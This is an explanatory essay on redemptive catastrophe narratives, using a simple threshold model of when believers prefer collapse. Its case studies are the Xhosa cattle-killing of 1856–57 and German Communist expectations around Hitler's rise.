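# Redemptive catastrophe narratives and attitudes to AI risk

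## What a redemptive catastrophe narrative is

A redemptive catastrophe narrative is a story in which the present order must collapse before a better one can come. In the best-known versions, which are religious, God destroys a wicked world and founds a kingdom for the faithful. Revolutionaries and white supremacists have told the story without God, and some critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry see it in the way technologists talk about machines that will surpass humans. The practical worry is that people who believe disaster will lead to a better world may accept dangers, or impose them on others, that anybody else would refuse. James Hughes (2008) argued in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* that such expectations bias people's judgement of threats to the whole species. But people also take terrible risks out of hunger, fear or ambition, so finding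 the story in someone's speeches does not show why that person acted.

A redemptive catastrophe narrative has four parts: a present too corrupt to mend, a collapse that has to come first, a group that survives the collapse or inherits what follows, and a renewed world. The most important feature is that the collapse is a necessary part of the plan. People who accept some chance of disaster for the sake of a benefit, as a town does when it lets a chemical plant open, don't hold this view, because a disaster would mean their plan had failed. Nor does a historian who finds that some good came out of a war, since the historian need not think the war was the only way to get it. Someone who wants everything smashed, with no thought for what comes after, doesn't hold it either, because they have no renewed world in mind.

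### Millenarianism, catastrophic and progressive

Scholars of religion have studied such beliefs mostly under the heading of millenarianism or millennialism, two nearly interchangeable terms. The name comes from the book of Revelation, where Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the last judgement. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a research centre on apocalyptic movements, lists related ideas in the Muslim expectation of the Mahdi, Hindu traditions about a future incarnation of Vishnu, and Buddhist movements that await the next Buddha.

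Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval and Reformation sects, gave the classic definition, in which millenarians expect a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and brought about by supernatural agencies. By "total" Cohn meant perfection rather than improvement. The historian of religions Catherine Wessinger loosens this definition in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024). Wessinger keeps the imminent passage to a collective salvation, but allows that the salvation may be heavenly as well as earthly, may be less than total, and may come about with the help of humans working to a divine or superhuman plan.

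Wessinger distinguishes two patterns, of which only the first is a redemptive catastrophe narrative. Catastrophic millennialists believe humanity is in constant decline, and expect a superhuman agent to destroy the world and create a kingdom for the elect. In one variation, humans fight a revolution to bring this about. Progressive millennialists believe humanity is improving, and that people who follow the plan can build the perfected society themselves.

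Progressive millennialism need not be gradual or peaceful, though Wessinger at first expected such movements to be peaceful. Contributors to a volume that Wessinger edited in 2000 classed the Great Leap Forward, the Khmer Rouge and Nazism as progressive millennialism, because their followers believed in progress and killed in its name. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China at speed in 1958–1962, starved about thirty million people. Under the Khmer Rouge, about two million Cambodians died of hunger, overwork and execution. Wessinger concedes that the distinction between progressive and catastrophic millennialism tends to break down among revolutionaries, who divide the world into good and evil whichever pattern they follow. The distinction is still useful for the question of risk. The Chinese famine was a consequence of a plan for abundance, while in a catastrophic narrative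 the ruin is a stage of the story. A large death toll alone is therefore not evidence that the people responsible held a redemptive catastrophe narrative.

Avertive apocalypticism can also superficially resemble the catastrophic pattern. Its believers think that disaster is near but that the right response can still prevent it. That response can range from saying the rosary to murder. Wessinger places the Holocaust in this category because the Nazis believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. A group's expectations can also change over time. Believers tend to expect catastrophe more strongly when they feel persecuted, and movements at ease with their neighbours tend to expect it later. Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions whom Wessinger cites, calls this more comfortable outlook "managed millennialism", in which members expect salvation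 soon enough for their efforts to count, but not so soon as to upset their daily lives.

These narratives do not require a god, and CenSAMM's definition includes secular movements. The entry cites strands of Marxism, in which historical progress and revolution bring about collective change, and the thousand-year Reich that the Nazis proclaimed at the Nuremberg rally of 1934. It also warns that liberals have used the vocabulary of millenarianism to dismiss rivals on the left and the right as fanatics. The warning is fair, because resembling Revelation does not make a doctrine false, and someone who predicts an economic crisis or a dangerous machine may have good evidence.

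### Expecting, accepting, welcoming and causing

In a passage of the Babylonian Talmud, several rabbis discuss the suffering that will precede the Messiah. The website intertextual.bible dates the passage to about 450–550 CE. "Let the Messiah come, but after my death," says Ulla, and Rabba says the same. Rav Yosef asks to be there and is willing to undergo all the pain and disgrace. All of them expect the catastrophe and want what follows it, but only Rav Yosef accepts that he will have to suffer for it himself. Ulla's wish would leave the suffering to whoever is alive when the Messiah comes. None of the rabbis proposes to bring the suffering about.

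Expecting a catastrophe, accepting it, welcoming it and causing it are distinct in other cases too. A person who expects a catastrophe believes it will happen, but may be working hard to prevent it. About a third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetimes, according to the preprint *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive…*, and that expectation does not commit any of them to hastening the end. A person who accepts a catastrophe for the sake of a better world would prefer to reach that world without it, but will tolerate the loss (their own or other people's) if there is no other way. Someone who welcomes it is glad that it is approaching and treats bad news as good news. Someone who causes it acts to bring it about, and may do so with regret.

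The historian Richard Landes, in *Apocalyptic Millenial Movements are Winning the War for Minds*, calls the last attitude "active cataclysmic". Movements of this kind hold that only vast destruction can open the way to the new world and that they are the agents of that destruction. Landes ranks them among the most dangerous apocalyptic movements and holds them responsible for tens of millions of deaths. A passive cataclysmic faith waits for God to act, according to *Varieties of Apocalypse*, a review of Landes's work in First Things. Landes suggests that disappointment can switch a group from passive to active or back, so a group's attitude at its founding is a poor guide to its attitude ten years later.

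People can welcome a catastrophe for different reasons. Psychologists measure a "need for chaos", a desire to destroy the established order so as to start anew. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave German versions of the questionnaire to 817 people and found two separate factors in the original seven items. One was the wish for chaos in order to rebuild. A typical item describes fantasies of a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. The other was enjoyment of destruction, such as getting a kick out of disasters in foreign countries. Only the rebuilding factor fits a redemptive catastrophe narrative. But the two factors were strongly correlated, so a person's stated hope for renewal is weak evidence that destruction doesn't also appeal to them. High scores are rare. In the earlier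 English-language research, the most common score on the seven items was the lowest possible one.

### The arithmetic of collapse

A simple model shows how the narrative can change what a person chooses. Let the present be worth V0 and the renewed world Vr. The collapse costs L, and renewal follows it with probability q; if renewal fails, what follows is worth 0. On average, then, collapse is worth q × Vr − L, and a person who goes by averages prefers it to the present when

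q × Vr − L > V0, which is the same as q > (V0 + L) / Vr.

Suppose that Vr = 100 and L = 30. Someone who values the present at 10 prefers collapse once q passes 0.4, while someone who values it at 60 prefers collapse only once q passes 0.9. If both put q at 0.6, collapse is worth 30 to each of them, so the first prefers collapse and the second prefers the present. They have the same risk perception, meaning their judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is, but different risk tolerance, meaning how much of that harm they are willing to accept.

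Despising the present is only one way to lower the threshold. The table starts from a person who values the present at 60 and changes one quantity at a time.

| What changes | V0 | Vr | L | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 30 | 0.9 |
| The believer despises the present | 10 | 100 | 30 | 0.4 |
| The believer inflates the promise | 60 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.09 |
| The believer discounts the losses | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.6 |

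Certainty leaves the threshold at 0.9 but raises q above it. A believer who thinks prophecy or the laws of history guarantee renewal sets q at 1, which makes collapse worth 70, more than a present worth 60.

The parts of the narrative match the terms of this calculation quite closely, though nobody in the historical record explicitly worked it out. Seeing the present as corrupt lowers V0. Expecting perfection, which Cohn called total salvation, raises Vr, and if perfection is infinitely valuable, any q above zero is enough to make collapse preferable. Sharply dividing the elect from the wicked removes the losses of the wicked from L. Someone can therefore come to prefer collapse by skewing several of these estimates slightly in its favor, without being especially cruel or gullible about any one of them.

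A fatalist who expects the collapse may also be careless about causing it, even without wanting it. Suppose that it will come with probability p whatever the person does, and that q and L are unchanged. The gain from bringing it on is then (1 − p) × (q × Vr − L − V0). The threshold for q is the same, but any gain or loss is smaller. With V0 at 60 and q at 0.5, causing the collapse makes things worse by 40 if it would otherwise never have come, but by only 4 if it had a 90 per cent chance of coming anyway.

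If humans go extinct, none are left to inherit, so q is zero and collapse is worth −L, which is worse than any present with positive value. Religious believers can avoid this result because they believe the dead can inherit a heavenly kingdom. A secular believer has to count a nonhuman as the heir, such as an AI that replaces humanity. L then includes every human life, unless the believer discounts those as well.

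### Testing whether the belief mattered

The model shows how a narrative could change a choice. To find out whether it did in a particular case, we need to know whether the belief came before the act, whether believers acted differently from unbelievers in the same circumstances, who was harmed, and what else could explain what happened.

In *The Role of Beliefs in Motivating Involvement in Terrorism* (2021), the terrorism researcher Bart Schuurman argues that people more often adopt extremist views after joining an extremist group than before. Most members of the Red Army Faction, the West German left-wing terrorist group, knew little of Marx and Lenin until they had time to read in prison. A doctrine learned after an act can be used to justify it but cannot have caused it. Schuurman was responding to Lorne Dawson, a scholar of new religious movements who criticizes terrorism researchers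 for playing down religious conviction. But Schuurman agrees with Dawson that beliefs motivate violence, and that people with only a shallow knowledge of a doctrine can still act on it sincerely.

Schuurman's own case, a Dutch jihadist circle known as the Hofstadgroup, shows why comparison matters. Its several dozen participants appeared to share similar convictions and had broadly similar backgrounds and social networks, yet only a handful carried out or planned violence. One of them murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, and Schuurman thinks extremist belief almost entirely consumed him. Another had come to hate the Dutch justice system after his arrest, and a third wanted some of the hero-worship the murderer was getting. A belief common to the whole circle cannot by itself explain why only a few members turned to violence. Studying the circle alone also cannot show what its members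 would have done without that belief. That would require comparing them with unbelievers under the same pressures, and historical cases rarely allow a clean comparison.

People who risk their own lives and property give better evidence of belief than people who risk someone else's, because they would lose a lot by pretending. When the losses fall on outsiders, the act is equally consistent with a sincere conviction that the losses are justified and with indifference to them.

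Other explanations are hardest to rule out when a crisis contributes to both the belief and the act. In the *apocalypse!* roundtable, a discussion on the website of the American television series *Frontline*, the political scientist Michael Barkun says that the dominant view among scholars is that large-scale millennialism needs some sense of crisis to set it off. Desperate people also take extreme action without any prophecy. Barkun adds that pessimists may choose catastrophic ideas, but that a society full of such ideas may also make people fatalistic.

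The deaths of the Branch Davidians, a religious community outside Waco, Texas, show how the answers can support different conclusions. Their earlier prophet Lois Roden had taught in 1978 that the faithful would undergo a baptism by fire, so the belief long predated the fire of 19 April 1993, in which seventy-six people died. Wessinger thinks it likely that the Branch Davidians resorted to violence in the last minutes, and that their leader David Koresh may have taken the day's events as a sign that the prophecy was due. But by then federal agents had besieged the building for weeks and attacked it for some six hours with tanks and tear gas. Thirty-five people had come out during the first twenty-four days of the siege. The harm fell on those who stayed and on twenty-two children, the oldest thirteen, who had no real say in the matter. The prophecy may explain how people inside understood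 the assault, but it does not explain why the assault took place. On Wessinger's account, a theology of this kind matters a great deal when outsiders' actions seem to fulfil it.

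## The Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57

In 1856 and 1857 most of the Xhosa, a people of what is now the Eastern Cape in South Africa, killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. A teenage girl named Nongqawuse had told them that if they did this, the dead would rise and bring new herds. About 40,000 people starved. The believers were risking their own food, so there is little reason to doubt that most were sincere. Some of their neighbours faced much the same pressures but refused to slaughter their cattle, which gives historians an unusual chance to compare believers with unbelievers.

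### War, land loss and lungsickness

The Xhosa had been losing land to the Cape Colony for decades. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires 1986) describes large losses in the frontier wars of 1812 and 1819. In 1847 Britain annexed about half of Xhosa country as British Kaffraria. Xhosa there revolted in 1850, and British troops burned their crops and took whatever cattle they could find. When the war ended in 1853, many families had no cattle or seed corn. George Grey, who arrived as governor in late 1854, then appointed British magistrates to take over the chiefs' courts and revenues. King Sarhili also had a grievance over the death of his father, King Hintsa, who had entered a British camp in 1835 on a promise of safety. According to South African History Online, the British held Hintsa prisoner, shot him in the back when he tried to escape, and mutilated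 his body.

Lungsickness, a bacterial disease of cattle, came from Europe by ship in about 1853 and had reached British Kaffraria by early 1855. It killed about 100,000 Xhosa cattle, including 2,400 of Chief Phatho's 2,500. Cattle supplied milk and meat, were given as bridewealth and fines, and served as sacrifices to the ancestors, so a man who lost his herd also lost most of his standing. The Xhosa took sensible measures against the disease, burning the pasture around their herds, keeping strange cattle out and driving their own into the mountains. Sarhili put more than twenty people to death for witchcraft or for breaking quarantine. But an infected animal could look healthy for months, and some herds collapsed a year and a half after their owners thought the danger had passed.

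### Nongqawuse's prophecy

By October 1855 five prophets in the districts with cattle disease were telling people to kill their cattle and stop cultivating. Rumours of British defeats in the Crimean War had raised hopes of rescue, and some prophets said that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors on their way home. Nongqawuse, who lived beyond British rule near the Gxarha river, began to prophesy in April 1856. The Xhosa historian William Gqoba published the fullest account of her vision in 1888. In it, two men who had died long ago told her that the people must slaughter all their living cattle, because "defiled hands" had reared them, and that the whole nation would then rise from the dead. The people also had to give up witchcraft, leave their fields unplanted, and build new houses, grain pits and cattle-folds.

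*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) shows that believers expected not only the return of their relatives but also that the old would be young again, the blind would see, and food, clothing and animals would come out of the ground. Their beliefs contained all four parts of a redemptive catastrophe narrative, from a corrupted world to a renewed one that the faithful would inherit. They accepted the loss of nearly everything they owned, but they expected plenty to follow quickly and did not expect famine.

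Sarhili visited Nongqawuse, was convinced, and endorsed the order to slaughter cattle. She set the resurrection for mid-August 1856. Nothing happened, and further disappointments followed in November, January and February. The movement ended after a last failure in May 1857.

By then the Xhosa had slaughtered an estimated 400,000 cattle. Peires estimates that 40,000 people starved to death and at least another 40,000 left home in search of food. Of those who left, 29,142 had registered as labourers in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. Akbulut (2025), in *Güney Afrika'da Xhosa Halkı ve İngiliz Misyonerleri ile Çatışması*, estimates 35,000 to 50,000 deaths.

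Historians often repeat Peires's figure that 85 per cent of Xhosa men took part. He calculated it indirectly, by comparing colonial population returns for January and December 1857 in the seven most affected chiefdoms of British Kaffraria. Only 16.6 per cent of the men were still there in December. Peires inferred that the rest had killed their cattle and gone to look for food, and since some of those who stayed were also believers, he estimated "at least 85 per cent". But the returns do not record what anyone believed, and unbelievers surrounded by starving neighbours had reasons to leave too. In his 1987 paper Peires also applied the figure to all Xhosa men, which a count of seven badly affected chiefdoms cannot support.

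### Who slaughtered and who refused

The Xhosa called believers *amathamba*, "soft ones", and unbelievers *amagogotya*, "hard ones". In his 1986 paper, Peires tested several possible explanations for the split, starting with the disease.

| People | Lungsickness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of Sarhili, Mhala and Phatho | Heavy | Led the slaughter |
| Sandile's Ngqika Xhosa | Arrived late | Few killed before August 1856; most did later |
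| Chief Feni | Broke out in his herds in April 1857 | Refused for eleven months, then slaughtered |
| Chief Anta's people | None or light | Refused |
| Chief Toyise's people | Heavy | Most refused |
| The Mfengu | Heavy, with reported losses of 90 per cent and more | Nearly all refused |

Peires concludes that lungsickness was a necessary cause of the cattle-killing but not a sufficient one. The claim that it was not sufficient is well supported, because the Mfengu and Toyise's people suffered badly and still kept their remaining cattle. The claim that it was necessary depends heavily on Anta, whose chiefdom was the only one to refuse entirely. Peires writes that the disease never reached Anta's herds, but his own table of the chiefs lists it there as light. Feni's case is stronger evidence, since he refused while his cattle were healthy and gave in when they fell ill, by which time four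 of Nongqawuse's dates had passed.

The history of the prophecy also suggests that the cattle-killing required both the belief and the epidemic. Between 1816 and 1819 a prophet named Nxele told the Xhosa to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn, and promised that the ancestors and new herds would rise. There was no epidemic then, and no mass destruction of food followed. The Mfengu, who had the epidemic but did not share the belief, did not destroy their food en masse either.

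The Mfengu are an imperfect comparison, however. They had fought on the colony's side, gained land from it, and leaned towards Christianity, so they had more reason to value the present. Toyise was also a client of the colonial government, but he was not a Christian, and he was the last chief in British Kaffraria to execute a man for witchcraft.

Hostility to the British does not neatly separate believers from unbelievers. Anta, who had shot one of his own brothers to stop him surrendering to the British, refused to slaughter his cattle, while Phatho, a former British ally, became a keen believer. Land loss does not explain the split either, because Sarhili, Mhala and Phatho led the killing though they had lost no land in the war of 1850–53. Nor did unbelievers reject prophecy in general. Mjuza expected his father, Nxele, to return from the dead and was ready to believe Nongqawuse until he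 visited her and decided she was a fake. Women overwhelmingly supported the movement, and some left husbands who insisted on planting, but families split in no consistent pattern.

Peires prefers a social and economic explanation. "Soft" was a compliment in Xhosa for a person who put the common good before self-interest. He argues that most believers were ordinary people whom war, drought and disease had nearly ruined, and who wanted to restore a society in which neighbours shared food. The core of the unbelievers were men who had done well out of the colonial economy. Soga, a leading unbeliever in Sandile's chiefdom, sold his corn and meat instead of giving them away, and had eight wives when only about a fifth of Xhosa men had more than one. At least six of Sandile's 28 second-ranking councillors (21 per cent) were unbelievers, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of the whole chiefdom.

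The numbers are small, and Peires admits that the evidence is thin and that some rich men believed. His reading of the names is also open to dispute. Bradford and Qotole, in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, a translation of a Xhosa newspaper debate from 1888, connect *amagogotya* with *igogo*, a kind of seer. They say the word meant people who refused to believe or obey a seer, some of whom had learned to distrust all seers. If so, the name is weaker evidence about class. The link with wealth would remain, but selfishness isn't needed to explain it, because a man with a large, healthy herd had more to lose if Nongqawuse was wrong.

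### Having less to lose

Many owners expected their cattle to die whatever they did. In October 1855, months before Nongqawuse's first vision, an informant reported that people with a few cattle left were killing them rather than risk losing them to lungsickness. People could not eat the meat of an infected animal, and the law forbade them to sell the hide of one that had died of the disease. If they slaughtered an animal before it was infected, they could eat the meat and sell the hide.

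Suppose a family has ten cattle and expects the epidemic to kill eight. If it slaughters all ten now, it gives up the two it expected to keep but gets the meat and hides of ten. A family in a healthy district that slaughters its ten cattle gives up all ten. The first family can therefore act on a prophecy it only half believes, while the second needs to be far more confident. In the threshold model, the epidemic had already lowered the value of the present. Peires likewise writes that near-certainty of loss overwhelmed the owners' natural reluctance to slaughter.

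This reasoning doesn't extend to grain. Drought and blight had damaged the sorghum, but a family that refused to sow was giving up a crop that lungsickness could not harm. Sarhili at first kept his corn while killing cattle faster than his people could eat them, and he gave the disease as his reason. Destroying the corn and leaving the fields bare made sense only if the new people were coming. Before the August failure, many believers sold their cattle. Afterwards they refused good prices, sacrificed the animals, and sold only the hides, for very little, because Nongqawuse had said that the "breath" of the cattle must go to the spirits if the cattle were to rise again. An owner who only wanted to recover something from a dying herd would have taken the money. The epidemic may explain much of the early slaughter, but the loss of cattle became a famine because people believed the prophecy.

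### Why failure did not end the movement

Nongqawuse and her uncle Mhlakaza, who helped her spread the prophecy, explained each missed date by saying that the new cattle could not rise until all the old ones were dead, and that the unbelievers were still keeping theirs. A missed date therefore could not refute the prophecy as long as anyone in the country still owned a cow. After August, Sarhili also blamed those who had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them.

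The excuse made every unbeliever an obstacle to the whole nation's happiness. Believers tried to kill unbelievers' cattle and destroy their gardens, and the conflict came close to civil war. Gqoba wrote that many men slaughtered unwillingly because their relatives threatened them with spears. Seven of Chief Mhala's ten great councillors eventually gave in. Mhala's son Smith held out. When people told him that his refusal was killing his father, he replied that "I would kill him before I would kill my cattle". Gxabagxaba, a rich councillor of Sarhili's, killed his herd out of obedience, though he said he didn't believe the prophets. He went mad and died soon afterwards. Peires's 85 per cent must therefore include people who complied without believing, and the risk fell partly on people who had never chosen it.

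Waiting also became easier to justify as the losses grew. A family that had eaten its herd by August and sown nothing in the spring had little more to lose by waiting for the next prophesied date.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous psychological study by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, seems to describe the same behaviour. It follows a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the group had shown little interest in recruits beforehand. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the members began to seek publicity. Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and have fellow believers to support them, will hold on to it after events refute it and reassure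 themselves by winning converts. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance.

Bunk reports that Festinger's papers opened to researchers in early 2025. They contradict much of the book. Kelly (2025) found in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the group had recruited energetically before the failure. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent announcements to editors, and members had worked hard to persuade visiting teenagers that they were among the chosen. After the prophecy failed, the group fell apart. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

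The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night of the failure he openly mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and went outside. When Laughead followed, Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Martin wrote her message about the saved world only after Riecken came back in and announced that his faith had returned.

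Kelly's standard for persistence is demanding, since it counts only belief in the flood prophecy and the message that replaced it. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. A commenter in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* added that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team would themselves be a good example of their theory, because they spread it after it had failed its test. Still, *When Prophecy Fails* is no longer evidence that failure makes believers recruit harder. Kelly also cites earlier studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses that did not find the effect.

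The Xhosa believers briefly behaved as Festinger would have predicted. After August 1856 they tried to win over Christian converts and sent word that whites should kill their cattle too. But they had a practical motive, since they thought other people's cattle were holding back the resurrection. Nongqawuse had set a condition that they could always find unmet, which explains their persistence without any special psychology of failed prophecy. Hunger eventually ended their waiting.

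### The dispute over causes

Peires calls the movement's central beliefs "neither irrational nor atavistic". Most Xhosa took an epidemic as a sign of witchcraft or of the spirits' anger. Executing suspected witches had not stopped this epidemic, so it was reasonable to conclude that the whole people's wrongdoing had tainted the herds, and sacrifice was the usual remedy. Resurrection wasn't a strange idea either, because the Xhosa thought of their dead as still present and missionaries had been preaching that the dead would rise. Mhala asked, "Why should not cattle rise as well as human beings?" These beliefs explain why so many people could take the prophecy seriously, but they don't show that the evidence for it was good. Mjuza, who shared most of them, looked into Nongqawuse's claims and rejected them.

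Bradford and Qotole object to how historians have told the story in recent decades. They argue that scholars have concentrated on Mhlakaza, whereas Gqoba and the others in the 1888 debate put Nongqawuse at the centre. They also say scholars have neglected the largely female profession of seers to which she belonged, and the Christian side of a movement whose followers Gqoba called her converts. They add that many historians treat lungsickness as the main reason for the slaughter, though the participants in the 1888 debate mention it in one sentence and give far more attention to malicious poisoning. The objection about Christianity has little force against Peires, who argues at length that the movement depended on biblical ideas. The objection about lungsickness is harder to judge, because the debate took place thirty years after the events. Letters from 1855 and 1856 repeatedly connect the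 slaughter with the disease, but colonial officials wrote many of them. Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited*, argues that religious belief mattered as much as the epidemic and other material causes, which fits the comparisons between chiefdoms better than either explanation alone.

Other writers see the slaughter as disease control. The historian JJ Klaas (2025), in *Rectifying the 'false' colonial narrative of Nongqawuse and the cattle culling*, calls it a culling, and eNCA's *Colonial narratives* reports his view that it was meant to halt a European cattle sickness. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) points out that before vaccines and antibiotics, killing infected and exposed animals was one of the few methods that worked. Nicholas (2025), in *Nongqawuse was not the primary cause of the 1856 Cattle Killing*, replied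 to Klaas that the disease was a contributory factor. The culling argument is a fair answer to anyone who calls the Xhosa mad, but it does not explain why they also destroyed grain and left fields unsown. Believers also sold many cattle in the first months, and those sales could have spread the infection to other herds.

Colonial policy contributed to the disaster before, during and after the famine. The wars and Grey's attack on the chiefs helped to create the despair in which the prophecy spread, and Akbulut argues that Grey's policies indirectly fuelled the movement. Grey claimed that the chiefs had plotted to starve their people into war, and the colonial authorities used this claim to justify seizing most of the Xhosa's land, which they gave to white settlers and African allies. Gqoba attacked the claim in 1888, and historians now reject it. When Peires was writing in the 1980s, most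 Xhosa blamed a plot by Grey to trick their ancestors. Peires rejected that explanation, and the five prophets of 1855 count against it, since they preached much the same message before Nongqawuse began.

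## Communists who expected to gain from disaster, 1930–1963

The Xhosa believers gave up their own herds to bring on a new world, while some twentieth-century communists expected to gain from disasters their enemies would cause. Leading German Communists thought a Hitler government would soon fail and leave power to them. Mao Zedong told foreign comrades that socialism would outlive a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, and J. Posadas, an Argentine Trotskyist, taught that such a war was inevitable. All of them believed capitalism was doomed, but they based quite different policies on that belief.

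### Older sayings about destruction

*The Reaction in Germany*, an 1842 essay by Mikhail Bakunin, ends with the line "The passion for destruction is a creative passion, too!" Bakunin, a Russian who later became a leading anarchist, signed it "Jules Elysard" and posed as a Frenchman. The essay is a work of Hegelian philosophy, written before he had studied socialism, though people often quote its last line as a call for violence. Bakunin calls the existing order "the Positive" and the democratic party "the Negative". The Negative exists only by destroying the Positive and must perish with it, after which comes "a new heaven and a new earth", a phrase from Revelation. This follows the pattern of a redemptive catastrophe narrative, except that a political order and a way of thinking must perish, rather than a large part of the population.

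The Russian radicals of the 1860s had a saying, "strike out right and left", from the critic Dmitry Pisarev. Pisarev reasoned that anything sound would survive the blow and anything that broke was rubbish, so striking out would destroy nothing of value. In *Strike out right and left*, a study of Russian nihilism, Petrov argues that these radicals had particular targets, such as the Tsar's autocracy, the Orthodox Church and their parents' customs, and did not reject morality or knowledge in general.

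People usually attribute a third saying, "the worse, the better", to the radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky, and sometimes to Lenin, generally without citing anything either of them wrote. Bakunin thought that destruction itself creates, whereas this saying is a theory about how hardship wins recruits. In the threshold model, hardship lowers the value of the present for millions of people who were not revolutionaries, so more of them will prefer an upheaval. Someone who reasons this way need not want society to collapse, and may only hope that a reform fails. The theory's weakness is that hardship can also drive people to a rival movement.

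### The German Communists and the "Third Period"

The Communist International, or Comintern, directed the world's Communist parties from Moscow. In 1928 it announced that capitalism had entered a "Third Period". The first had been the revolutionary upheaval after 1917, the second a partial recovery, and the third would bring economic crisis, war and revolution. The Wall Street crash a year later made the forecast look very good. According to Watson, in *Revolutionary Mass Propaganda*, the German Communist Party (KPD) thrived on the crises of the Depression, as the Nazis did. The table gives each party's percentage of the vote in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament.

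| Election | Social Democrats | Communists | Nazis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 29.8 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| September 1930 | 24.5 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| July 1932 | 21.6 | 14.3 | 37.3 |
| November 1932 | 20.4 | 16.9 | 33.1 |

Worse conditions did help the Communists, but by November 1932 they had gained about six points since 1928 and the Nazis about thirty.

The KPD nevertheless treated the Social Democrats as its main enemy. Stalin had called social democracy the moderate wing of fascism in 1924, and from 1929 the Comintern's standard term for Social Democrats was "social fascists". Communists argued that by winning workers small reforms, Social Democrats kept them loyal to a system that would otherwise lose their support. On this view, if capitalism was about to fall, the party that held workers back was the greatest obstacle to revolution. The KPD's tactic, the "united front from below", was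 to win over ordinary Social Democrats while refusing any agreement with their leaders.

This doctrine made it harder for the party to see the Nazis clearly. In December 1930 the KPD's newspaper announced that a fascist dictatorship had already arrived, under the conservative Catholic chancellor Heinrich Brüning. Anyone who believed that would see a Hitler government as more of the same. Kinner's history of the party, *Die verlorene Zukunft* (1998), describes its anti-fascism in these years as disoriented.

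In the summer of 1931 the nationalist right forced a referendum on dissolving the parliament of Prussia, Germany's largest state, to bring down its Social Democratic government. The KPD leadership at first stayed out, then joined the campaign on instructions from Moscow and called it the "Red Referendum". About 37 per cent of the electorate voted in favour, well short of the majority needed. Trotsky, whom Stalin had exiled, wrote that no worker would understand how campaigning alongside fascists against Social Democrats could unite the party with Social Democratic workers. Chancellor Franz von Papen removed the Prussian government by decree on 20 July 1932. *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975) connects its removal with the Communists' and Nazis' attempt of the year before.

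### "After Hitler, our turn"

Later writers often give "After Hitler, our turn" as a KPD slogan, and many credit it to the party's chairman, Ernst Thälmann, but they seldom cite a speech or resolution that contains it. The idea is easier to document. In October 1931 Hermann Remmele, another of the party's leaders, told the Reichstag that the Communists were not afraid of the fascists. He said the fascists would ruin themselves in office faster than any other government, and the workers would unite and sweep them away. On 1 April 1933, two months after Hitler became chancellor, the leadership of the Comintern resolved that his dictatorship was speeding up the revolution by destroying people's illusions about democracy and freeing them from the influence of the Social Democrats.

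Only Remmele's speech is evidence of what Communists expected beforehand. The resolution came after a crushing defeat, when the Comintern needed to explain why its policy had been right. The resolution is the purest example of "the worse, the better" in the episode, but it cannot have caused anything the party did before January 1933.

The KPD also did not try to put Hitler in power. Coppi's *KPD im Zweifrontenkrieg* ("The KPD in a War on Two Fronts") describes a party fighting in two directions at once. Its members fought the Nazis in the streets and often died doing so, and the party called for a general strike on the day Hitler took office. These actions fit a party that expected a Nazi government to be brief and survivable much better than one that welcomed it.

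Orders from Moscow, rather than the forecast of collapse, explain a good deal of the policy. Thälmann became chairman with Stalin's direct support, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Ernst Thälmann Speaks at the Dedication of the Memorial*. When Remmele learned at a Comintern youth meeting that Stalin personally wanted a more moderate line, he hurriedly wrote to Berlin, telling his colleagues to study the new material at once. Communists in France, Britain and the United States adopted the same "social fascist" doctrine in the same years, although none of them faced a Hitler at home. They all dropped it in 1934 and 1935, when Moscow decided that it needed allies against Germany. Official Communist histories later blamed the errors on individuals such as Remmele and his colleague Heinz Neumann, and maintained that the basic line had been correct. Marxistarkivet, a Swedish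 archive of Marxist texts, rejects that excuse in its introduction to one such history.

German Communists also had reasons to hate the Social Democrats, and could refuse to work with them for those reasons alone, without believing any theory of history. In January 1919 troops serving a Social Democratic government murdered the KPD's founders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht. In May 1929 the Berlin police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about thirty people while suppressing banned May Day marches. From 1930 the Social Democrats tolerated Brüning's cuts to wages and benefits in order to keep the Nazis out.

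Trotsky was as sure as Thälmann that capitalism would fall and socialism would follow, but he urged the KPD to ally with the Social Democrats because he thought that Hitler in power would crush the entire workers' movement. The same narrative was therefore compatible with opposite policies, and the two men differed mainly in how dangerous they thought Hitler was. The belief in collapse probably made Moscow's line easier for German Communists to accept, since a short Nazi government seemed tolerable if a revolution was coming anyway, but it is unlikely to have produced that line. An alliance might not have stopped Hitler, because President Hindenburg appointed him and the two workers' parties together never had a majority.

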